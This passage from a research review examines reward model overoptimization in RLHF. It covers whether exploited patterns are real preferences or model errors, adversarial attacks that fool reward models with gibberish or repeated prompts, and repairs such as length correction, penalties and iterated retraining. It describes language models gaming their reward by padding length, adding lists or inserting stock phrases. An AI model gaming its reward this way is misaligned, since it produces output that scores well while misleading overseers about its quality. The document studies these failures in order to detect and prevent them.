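Later studies have extended the curves without settling what the terms mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. If we can't tell from the data whether the fall is βd² or βd log d, we are unlikely to learn from them which mechanism caused it.

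Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 preference comparisons and found that the peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 80.3% for the square root of the number of comparisons.

Their theory also explains why gold reward initially rises in proportion to d. If gold rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than 1.41σd. But the theory doesn't explain why gold reward later falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the two agree on average, and a larger KL budget can't lower the expected gold reward. Gold reward would level off once the information in the comparisons was used up. The declines in experiments must therefore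 come from reward models that fall short of this ideal. That is consistent with both extremal failure and ordinary model error.

The rise and fall may also be less common now than the 2022 curves suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using up to 32 responses per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations, Eurus-RM-7B on a programming test, met their strict definition of a rise and fall. Correctness there peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Three other reward models did worse than random selection on the same test from n = 2 onward, including one with 340 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used far larger n and much smaller reward models, so the results don't conflict.

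### The prediction about retraining

Gao and colleagues drew a prediction from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times during a run, and each stage covers a distance of d/k. If distances add up and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. In the forum post, leogao expressed this as a prediction that repeated RLHF will reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart.

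The extremal half makes sense, because new comparisons cover the responses that optimization has made common. The regressional half is mostly an assumption, because keeping α the same in every round presupposes that retraining can't improve it. When regressional error comes from random mistakes in the learned weights, new comparisons should reduce it too, especially on the responses the optimizer currently favors. Only error that more data can't remove, such as variation in quality that the reward model can't detect, should remain.

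The formula also predicts too much gold reward when each stage is short. Once d/k is below 1, the predicted gold reward exceeds αd, which would mean that retraining had more than canceled the falling term. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds, with improvements leveling off after about three.

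### A difference in kind or in degree

Since the taxonomy appeared, forum users have disputed whether regressional and extremal failure are distinct. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height throughout the range, choosing players by height works as well at the top as anywhere else. Selection still loses something because height is an imperfect measure of ability, but height hasn't become a worse measure. The post favors reserving the term for whatever goes wrong beyond that loss.

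Others have suspected that extremal failure is just a more severe form of regressional failure. For example, someone who judges their ideas by how many people agree will be slightly misled if they have some influence over those people and badly misled if they are a dictator, but the error seems to be the same type in both cases.

Garrabrant maintained that the two failures differ in kind, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* has an example that supports this. Suppose the proxy and the goal are jointly normal, say with a correlation of 0.8, and only points within a distance of 4 from the center are possible. The average goal rises with the proxy to about 2.1 when the proxy is 2.9. Beyond that, the boundary matters more than the correlation, and the average goal falls to 0.75 when the proxy is 3.9 and to zero when it is 4. Without the boundary, the average goal would be 3.2 when the proxy is 4 and would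 keep rising. The regressional loss exists with or without the boundary, but strong selection lowers the average goal only when there is a boundary.

This shows a real difference in how quality responds to selection, but it doesn't show that the harmful region is unfamiliar. All the points near the boundary belong to the original distribution, so someone with enough samples could have measured the decline in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) instead links the distinction to interpolation and extrapolation, and calls extremal failure harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. That description suits a cutoff at 1,000 tokens better than it suits diminishing returns to length, where quality declines gradually.

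A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raised a similar objection. The commenter found independent error implausible because people usually worry about a proxy that works in ordinary situations and fails in others. For instance, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. The authors replied that they had assumed independence to study the regressional case by itself and to show that bad outcomes are possible even there.

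The use of these labels has also changed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a failure regressional when the proxy correlates with the goal on the training distribution but the correlation weakens under optimization. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. Their classification depends partly on what the designer assumed. If an overlooked factor affects the measure, they count the failure as regressional when the factor is distributed like the error the designer expected, and as extremal when it is distributed differently.

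Much of the disagreement comes from confusing where the selected responses lie relative to the training data with whether a higher score still means higher expected quality. The first is a matter of degree because coverage thins out gradually, while the second is a yes-or-no question at any given score. Neither property determines the other. Heavy-tailed error can reverse the relationship between score and quality among familiar responses, while a feature whose benefit levels off outside the familiar range may never do any harm. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted measure whether quality still rises with optimization, but their extremal interpretation of those curves is a claim about where the responses lie.

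## Telling a real feature from a model error

A curve of gold reward can show that optimization has started to do harm, but not whether the exploited pattern ever predicted people's choices. Finding that out requires testing the pattern itself, and there are four main ways to do so.

| Test | If yes | If no | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: does the exploit also fool reward models trained separately? | The models share whatever it exploits | It probably exploits an error peculiar to one model | A common pretrained base can give models the same error |
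| Relabelling: can a new model learn ordinary preferences from pairs in which only the exploit supports the label? | The exploit contains a feature that predicts preferences | There is no sign of such a feature | Small edits can hide a real feature |
| Editing: does the score move when someone changes the feature and keeps the content? | The reward model responds to the feature itself | It responds to something that usually accompanies the feature | The edit may change other things too |
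| Audit: did the pattern occur in the training comparisons, mainly in preferred responses? | The labels could have taught it | The labels probably didn't teach it | The pattern may stand in for a feature nobody measured |

Suppose every optimized answer ends with an offer of further help. Deleting the offer and rescoring the answer shows whether the reward model rewards it. A lower score confirms that the offer is worth investigating but doesn't show whether it is a real feature or an error, because a reward model responds to both. Counting offers in the training comparisons then shows whether the model could have learned to reward them from annotators' choices.

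### Transfer and the pretrained base

An exploit that works on several reward models may not come from people's preferences. Developers usually build a reward model on a pretrained language model, and two reward models with the same base can inherit a bias that neither learned from the human comparisons used to train it. This bias is a model error because it reflects no regularity in those comparisons, yet it transfers as a real feature would.

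*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such preferences by scoring single words as answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among the ten leading reward models tested, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about success and ability higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked words about love and friendship higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any preference training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had found that the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variation in how much reward models' word rankings differed.

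To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap between them narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. When they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both others after that many. A preference for a certain style of answer could pass from base model to reward model in the same way, although one-word answers about values aren't exploits.

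A transfer test would be more informative if it varied the base model and the comparisons separately. If an exploit works on models with different bases trained on the same comparisons, but fails on models with the same base trained on other comparisons, it probably comes from the comparisons. The opposite result suggests that it comes from the base model.

Even a feature that transfers between reward models with different base models may be a shared error, since developers pretrain different language models on much the same web text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. These errors were substantially correlated, especially between more accurate models. If reward models inherit this tendency, transfer will become weaker evidence that a feature is real as base models improve.

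A failure to transfer can also mislead, because a strong reward model may have learned a subtle but useful feature that weaker ones missed. An attack on that feature would fool only the strong model.

### Ensembles with different seeds

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them. An exploit gets past it only if it fools enough of the members, so an ensemble is a kind of test of whether exploits transfer between models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used ensembles to separate the influence of the pretrained base model from that of fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds,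 which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. When choosing the best of 16 responses, however, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. A response that one model picked scored higher with models from the same pretraining run than with models from other runs. All 25 had trained on the same comparisons, so this extra agreement must have come from sharing a pretrained model.

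Much of the extra agreement was probably error, because mixing pretraining runs gave better results. In best-of-n on summaries, a larger reward model preferred the response picked by a single reward model to the original model's response 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the proxy's rose. This happened most often with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and only at the smallest size with pretraining ensembles.

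PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. The larger reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as the models it was checking, and probably shared some of their mistakes. It also belonged to the same family of pretrained models, so this result doesn't show whether the shared comparisons or the shared family made it detect less.

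Some patterns got past even the pretraining ensembles.

| Task | After reinforcement learning | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About 50% of answers contain lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contain lists |
| Summaries of forum posts | Length doubles, and so does a measure of copying from the post | Preferred summaries are slightly longer and copy slightly more |
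| Factual news summaries | Summaries become shorter and contain fewer numbers | Labels say whether one text supports another, not which summary is better |

Length and copying look like features that the labels really did favor, but that optimization increased far too much. The short news summaries may also reflect a real pattern, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models led to this same simple strategy, which would explain why ensembles helped little on that task. Lists are harder to explain, because on average the labels didn't favor them.

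### Shared errors that scores can't reveal

Adding more reward models wouldn't settle what a shared pattern is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a short argument. Write the score from judge j as the response's quality plus that judge's error:

score_j = q + e_j.

Now let h be any amount that varies from response to response and averages zero. Adding h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error gives

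score_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h),

which is the same score. For example, suppose five reward models all score confident answers two points higher than hesitant ones. Their scores are equally consistent with confident answers really being two points better and with all five making the same two-point mistake. A transfer test uses nothing but scores, so it can't tell these apart however many models it includes. The deciding evidence has to come from outside, for example from fresh human judgments or answers that someone can verify.

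Disagreement between judges also doesn't reveal an error they share. Suppose four judges have a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.1. Their average score has an error variance of 1.025, but their scores vary around that average with a variance of only 0.075. With no shared error and individual errors of variance 1, the average has an error variance of 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.75. The second panel therefore has ten times the disagreement of the first but about a quarter of the error variance.

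When J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that panels of four reward models were worth only about 1.5. That implies an average correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth just 1.8.

The estimate that the four judges are worth 1.5 independent ones may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab measured each judge's error against another reward model, and they prove that random mistakes in such a reference look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If the reference's error variance were 1.25 times that of each judge, four independent judges would also appear to be worth only 1.5. The references seem unreliable, since two of them, from different model families, had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended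 prompts.

### Gibberish and searches for disagreement

The strongest evidence for model errors is the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found by optimization. It scored 43.8 on a leading reward model, compared with 17.5 for good answers and an average of −3.4 for random text. The model is unlikely to have learned from people's choices to score such text highly. But the paper reports no transfer test, so the high scores could come from chance errors in one model, from its pretrained base, or from fragments of real features in combinations that never occur in ordinary writing.

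Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether attacks on one reward model transfer to others. They trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. One target gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the target. They found weak transfer involving the Skywork target and none between the other two targets, both Nemotron models.

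This is less informative than it looks, because searching for disagreement between reward models favors errors they don't share. In the attack on the larger Nemotron model, the smaller one served as the second reward model, so the search selected against responses that would have fooled both. Nakkiran used the same principle to build adversarial images that exploit only model errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly score highly.

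In an experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues also tried ordinary optimization against the target alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The responses often remained good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. On new prompts, only 7.6% of them counted as successful attacks, compared with 100% for the disagreement search. The disagreement search therefore proves that serious model errors exist, but it provides little evidence of how many exploits in ordinary training rely on them.

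### Editing the feature

Editing a response shows which patterns affect a reward model's score, but researchers can only test patterns they have thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates coming up with them. It generated candidate explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 response pairs, then used edited responses to filter them. Six possible exploits remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Passing this filter is evidence that the score depends on a pattern, but it doesn't show whether the training labels favored that pattern.

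Some errors may be too specific to one model for anyone to guess. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a reward model's own scores to search for good responses that it scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high. This worked better than random edits or edits to attributes named in advance for finding the good responses, but only about as well for finding the bad ones. Exploits are bad responses with high scores, so the simpler edits may often be enough to find them.

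Isolating a feature can also change how people judge it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that list formatting correlated with human preference more strongly in their edited pairs than in the training comparisons, while jargon correlated less strongly. They suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between two responses. If so, a disagreement between a reward model and human judges on edited pairs doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned incorrectly from its training labels, because the original annotators may have barely noticed the feature.

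### Auditing the training comparisons

Researchers can avoid that problem by checking the labels directly, if they have access to the training data and know what to count. *UNMASK* (2026) searches automatically for surface features that correlate with the labels. In the safety category of RewardBench 2, a standard test set of comparisons for reward models, it found that a response's odds of being preferred were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. In the factuality category, the labels correlated with formatted headers.

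In the category for following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The researchers say they can't tell whether those comparisons contain no surface pattern or one their method can't express. RewardBench 2 is a test set, so the results illustrate the method but don't show what any reward model learned in training.

The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment show how hard it can be to interpret an audit. If lists are equally common in preferred and rejected answers, their usefulness is zero, and the rise in lists from 8% to 50% seems to be a clear model error. Several models would share that error, since the rise occurred with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble.

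Three other explanations are possible, however:

- The two rates are only approximate. If lists appeared in 8.5% of preferred answers and 7.5% of rejected ones, and never in both answers of a pair, the answer with the list would win 53% of the pairs in which only one had it.
- Lists may win for some prompts, such as requests for instructions, and lose for others. The average would then hide a real feature that optimization applied to the wrong prompts.
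- Annotators may have preferred well-organized answers, which are often written in paragraphs. A language model might find lists the easiest way to look organized.

Every run also started from the same language model, so a tendency of that model could have shaped all the results. Converting lists to paragraphs with the same content and rescoring them would show whether the reward models favored the lists themselves. Doing this separately for each type of prompt would test the second explanation.

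### A relabelling experiment for reward models

With images, the most informative test was to train a new classifier on data in which only the attack supported the label. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang did something close to the reverse, adding wrongly scored responses to the training data with correct labels so that a retrained model would score them properly. Relabelling would keep the wrong labels, to see whether the exploit teaches a new model anything true. It could work as follows:

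1. Train a reward model on ordinary comparisons.
2. In each pair, edit the rejected response until the reward model scores it above the preferred one, without changing its content.
3. Label the edited response as the preferred one. To a reader, nearly every label is now wrong.
4. Train a new reward model on these pairs alone, starting from a different pretrained base.
5. Test it on fresh, unedited comparisons with people's real choices.

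As with the fixed-target images, a model that learned only from what a reader can see would get fewer than half of the fresh comparisons right. To do better than 50%, a model would have to learn something from the edits that predicts ordinary preferences. The main advantage over a transfer test is that a shared error couldn't produce that result, because an error doesn't help predict people's fresh choices.

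Suppose that reward models are linear and that preferred responses lead by an average of 0.4 standard deviations in content and 0.2 in style, with the two leads independent and normally distributed. Ordinary training would then give an accuracy of 67%. The table shows the accuracy the new model would have on fresh comparisons, under these simple assumptions, when the edits raise style, a weak but real feature, and when they raise a pattern that never predicted the labels.

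| Size of the edit, in standard deviations | Edits raise style | Edits raise a meaningless pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 47.4% |

In this model, raising style by one standard deviation is just enough to cancel the preferred response's average lead in score. The new model then does no better than guessing, even though style is a real feature, because what it learns from the edits only offsets what it learns from the reversed content. The edits would therefore have to go well past the point where the ranking flips. The effects are small but measurable, since the standard error with 5,000 fresh comparisons is about 0.7 percentage points.

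The experiment would need at least two controls. A language model that rewrites the rejected responses may make them more polished, and the new model could do well by learning that people like polish. To prevent this, the same language model should also rewrite the preferred responses, without trying to change their scores. The researchers could also create a second set of edits that flip the first reward model's ranking but not those of several others, as Nakkiran did with images. If those edits work through model errors, the new model should learn nothing about ordinary preferences from them.

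A positive result would support the assumption in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* that the features behind flipped rankings predict preferences. But it would show only that they predict the labels. Determining whether they also predict quality would require testing the new model on careful expert judgments.

Gibberish would need a different experiment because it has no content to preserve. Researchers could train the new model on pairs of gibberish strings labeled by the first model's scores, then test it on ordinary comparisons. But Wallace's experiment with clothing pictures showed that labels can transfer what a model has learned even when the inputs are unrelated to the task. Repeating the training with random strings would show whether the optimized gibberish transfers anything more.

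## What repairs reveal about the cause

Each repair for reward hacking is an indirect test of what caused the exploits. Removing a feature's influence on the score should help if the reward model gives that feature too much weight. Collecting comparisons on optimized outputs should help if the original data didn't cover such outputs. If exploits survive a repair that worked as designed, they had at least one other source. For example, ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs removed some exploits but not the longer summaries that the labels favored. Repairs that only restrain the optimizer, such as a KL penalty, reveal less about the cause because they can reduce every kind of exploit.

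### Taking length out of the score

The simplest repair is to measure how a reward model's scores depend on length and subtract that dependence. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested one such published correction on five reward models. The correction fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses, then subtracts the curve's value from each score. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest, with and without the correction. The researchers fitted the curve on one set of prompts and tested the correction on another.

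The correction worked by its own measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. But that correlation is calculated across responses to all prompts, while best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. The table shows the average correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

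| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

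On AlpacaEval, the correction overshot for three of the four newer reward models, which ended up with a stronger correlation with length than before, but in favor of shorter answers. On GSM8K, all four ended up with a stronger correlation, and it favored longer answers.

For example, suppose a response's length is the sum of two independent parts, the typical length for its prompt, with variance 3, and the response's own deviation from that, with variance 1. The score rises by 0.4 per unit of the first part, perhaps because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher scores, but by only 0.1 per unit of the second. Over all responses, the slope of score on length is (0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.325. Subtracting 0.325 × length from the score brings the pooled correlation to zero, but the slope within each prompt becomes 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225. Best-of-n would then favor short answers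 more than twice as strongly as it used to favor long ones. The opposite error could arise in mathematics if harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, because the pooled slope would be negative and subtracting it would favor long solutions.

The effect on quality was small and mixed. In comparisons adjusted for length, the corrected choices did slightly worse than the originals for two reward models (48.2% and 48.7% wins), slightly better for two, and about the same for one. The largest change was on GSM8K, where one model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9% correct.

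The same study tested a second correction, which averages the difference between the reward model's internal representations of long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction before computing the score. On AlpacaEval this moved the within-prompt correlation between length and score toward zero for all five reward models and improved the choices of four of them, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. Those four had probably been giving length too much weight, which is a regressional failure. The fifth had slightly favored shorter answers, and its choices got worse (a 46.2% win rate) even though its correlation also moved close to zero. Its preference for brevity may have reflected a real difference in quality, or the removed direction may have carried other useful information.

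### What happens to the other features

Removing a feature from the score can lower quality even when the correction is exact. The proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* uses a score that is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each with variance 1. Under the ideal KL-penalized solution, each feature's average changes by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length therefore changes average quality by −c/β, where c is the covariance of length and quality in the original model's responses.

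Suppose β is 1 and the other covariances are zero. If c is 0.5, removing length reduces the gain in quality from 1.5 to 1. If c is −0.5, removing it raises the gain from 0.5 to 1. Part of the loss in the first case comes from weaker optimization, and at equal KL divergence the gain falls by only about 6%. Similarly, if confident answers tend to be short, removing length from the score makes the optimized answers more confident. These covariances describe the responses of the language model being optimized, so a test on a fixed set of other responses can't show which outcome to expect.

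The length-penalty experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* may be an example. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with three strengths of penalty. At the strongest, which subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, average length was 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. Stated confidence was 0.84 instead of 0.80, and accuracy on trivia questions was 41% instead of 56%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed. The paper attributes the lower trivia accuracy to a shift toward confidence, but confidence rose by only four percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, and the paper did not directly test whether confidence had come to matter more to the reward. The penalty may simply have been too strong.

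Most published repairs leave it unclear whether they removed a bias or shifted it. The paper surveys 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reports enough about other biases in the optimized outputs to rule out a shift.

### Penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for exploits in the outputs themselves. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A second language model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by half a point.

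Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while outside benchmarks peaked and then declined. In creative writing, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and averaged 56.0 near the end without penalties, compared with 62.1 and 60.8 with them. In clinical counseling, the penalties reduced the drop from 0.30 points to 0.08.

No single feature accounts for the hacking. In counseling, the method found 20 patterns, and replies from the model trained without penalties contained more than four of them on average. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These patterns look like reward model errors, but they may reflect real correlations with the labels. For example, readers who liked science fiction could have preferred stories containing "galactic".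 An audit of the training comparisons would test this. The penalties work in either case, so their success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Reward models trained to ignore a feature

Other researchers try to keep an unwanted feature out of the score from the start. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response's score would stay the same if only the unwanted feature were different. Pairs of responses that differ only in length, for example, are hard to produce, so the researchers instead require that the distribution of scores not depend on the feature, a weaker condition that follows from invariance under their assumptions.

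One repair groups responses by the feature's value and penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on the largest gap between two groups' average values of any function in a family of smooth functions, and is zero when the distributions match. The unconditional version compares all responses, while the conditional version makes the comparison separately within preferred responses and within rejected responses.

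In one test, researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred response 80% of the time and in the rejected one 20% of the time. If exactly one response in each pair has the phrase, the phrase's usefulness is 0.6. They then optimized a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

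A penalty aimed at the planted correlation reduced the behavior, which supports the view that a real correlation in the labels can cause an exploit. The size of the reduction is less certain. A prompt counts only if all 50 responses contain the phrase, so a model that used the phrase at random in 97% of its responses would score only about 22%. The paper also describes the measure as whether any of the 50 responses contains the phrase, which would make the reduction much larger. In the template for these prompts, the user's suggested answer is correct, so the phrase was true. The test therefore shows that training can suppress a planted phrase, but not that it prevents false agreement.

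The conditional version probably did better because the unconditional version penalizes correct scores in this test. Suppose a reward model ignores the phrase and gives every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0. Responses with the phrase then average 0.8 and those without it 0.2, because the phrase usually appeared in the preferred response. The unconditional penalty treats this gap as bias. The gap is zero among preferred responses alone and among rejected responses alone. As with the length correction, the result depends on which responses the method compares.

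The conditional version isn't always better, though. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews in data where every positive review was linked to a particular topic. Accuracy was about 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the unconditional penalty and 59% with the conditional one. They leave the reason to future work. Both versions also rely on the designer to name the spurious feature, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

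### Learning which features to ignore

Yang and colleagues try to do without that list. Their reward model divides its internal representation of a response into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. Training makes the causal part predict preferences while keeping as little other information as possible. A second scorer is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the representation is adjusted to make those predictions fail. A decoder must also reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which penalizes discarding information.

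On HH-RLHF, the new reward model was 72.3% accurate, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary one. In mathematics, a language model got 74.0% of final answers right when optimized against the new reward model and 67.8% when optimized against the ordinary one. In the clearest test, which again used a planted phrase, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, then to 30% of both kinds in the test data. The ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and the new one lost 1.7.

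Reliance on the phrase alone would not explain the full loss of 11.4 points. Suppose a reward model always ranked a response with the phrase above one without it, and otherwise kept its accuracy of 70.6%. If the phrase appears in each test response independently, 42% of pairs have it in only one response, so this model would lose 8.7 points. The planted phrase probably also kept the ordinary model from learning as much about everything else.

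However, the training objective doesn't separate causes of quality from other features that predict the label. The planted phrase predicted the label well, so by that objective it belongs in the causal part. The limit on information doesn't obviously exclude it either, because a fixed phrase takes little information to record. The robustness is a good empirical result, but the causal argument doesn't explain it. Assertiveness is a harder case because it does cause annotators to prefer a response, so a reward model that kept only the causes of preference would keep it.

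Some methods rely on assumptions about what makes a response good. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model which attributes make a response good, then train on pairs that differ in one of those attributes and on pairs labelled as ties that differ mainly in other ways. This requires no list of spurious features, but any mistake in the language model's list goes into the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a training signal for how well a response matches the prompt's intention, and reports a 3.6% gain in accuracy on RewardBench. The signal should penalize off-topic answers, but a padded or confidently wrong answer can still match the prompt's intention.

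### Retraining on optimized outputs

If exploits arise where the training data were thin, new comparisons on the optimized outputs should remove them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this over four rounds, using labels from a gold model. In each round, the researchers used the latest language model to generate comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and optimized against it.

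Gao and colleagues' formula led to the prediction that retraining reduces extremal but not regressional failure. The four-round experiment didn't estimate the formula's two terms, but its results are relevant to both halves of the prediction. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive, even when the reward model had trained only on the newest comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so the improvement probably came from a change in which responses the data covered, as the extremal half of the prediction implies.

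Reward models trained on the comparisons from all four rounds did even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The extra data probably reduced regressional failure too, contrary to the other half of the prediction. The evidence for this is weaker because the older comparisons also cover more kinds of response.

The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's language model, but this approach worked worst. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable. The language models that were continued overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds, so the damage from a faulty reward model can remain after the fault is gone.

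A little overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design, even though the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Baldo and colleagues found that retraining a reward model on the behaviors their method had discovered didn't prevent reward hacking either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, warns that evaluators and language models that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. This is likely whenever an exploit persuades the annotators, because they then favor it in the new comparisons.

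### Whether a reward model has to be robust

Some researchers argue that if people keep correcting a reward model, it only has to be accurate about the language model's current responses and doesn't need to withstand strong optimization. If a short stretch of optimization turns up an exploit, it appears in the next batch of comparisons, people mark it down, and the next reward model gives it a low score. Some attack would always work against any one reward model, but none is optimized against enough for this to matter. On this view, a fragile reward model only means that developers need more comparisons, and larger models tend to need fewer.

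One reply is that repair could require an impossibly large number of comparisons. Suppose exploits can combine any of 20 tricks. A reward model that learns to discount each trick individually needs about 20 corrections, while one that must be trained on every combination needs more than a million. Adversarial training has made models more robust but left them vulnerable, so it is unclear why ordinary feedback, which doesn't search for failures, would do better. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that repeated RLHF, which developers have used for Claude and Llama, usually samples new responses passively, relying on the language model's own randomness.

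*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, accepts that continuing feedback can reduce reward hacking, but warns that a system may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick them.

In the four-round experiment, 1,000 comparisons per round were enough to prevent the collapse, which supports correcting the reward model when the labels are reliable. The experiment also shows that correcting the reward model alone may not be enough, because the language model may also need to return to an earlier version. Neither more correction nor more robustness will help if people approve of the exploit.

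The table compares the main repairs.

| Repair | Mechanism addressed | Measured effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a fitted length curve (*Reward Bias Substitution*) | Too much weight on length | Pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 | Stronger within-prompt correlation on three of four newer models, in favor of short answers |
| Removing a length direction (*Reward Bias Substitution*) | Too much weight on length within a prompt | Better choices for four of five reward models | Worse choices for the fifth |
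| Length penalty in training (*Reward Bias Substitution*) | Optimization toward longer answers | Average length of 170 tokens instead of 204 | More stated confidence, and trivia accuracy of 41% instead of 56% |
| Penalties written during training (Baldo and colleagues) | Any undesirable pattern found in the outputs | Peak creative-writing score of 62.1 instead of 58.9 | The commonest patterns, at low rates |
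| Conditional MMD penalty (Wang and colleagues) | A named feature correlated with the labels | Prompts with the planted phrase in all 50 responses fell from 92.7% to 19.8% | Lower accuracy on film reviews, and any feature the designer didn't name |
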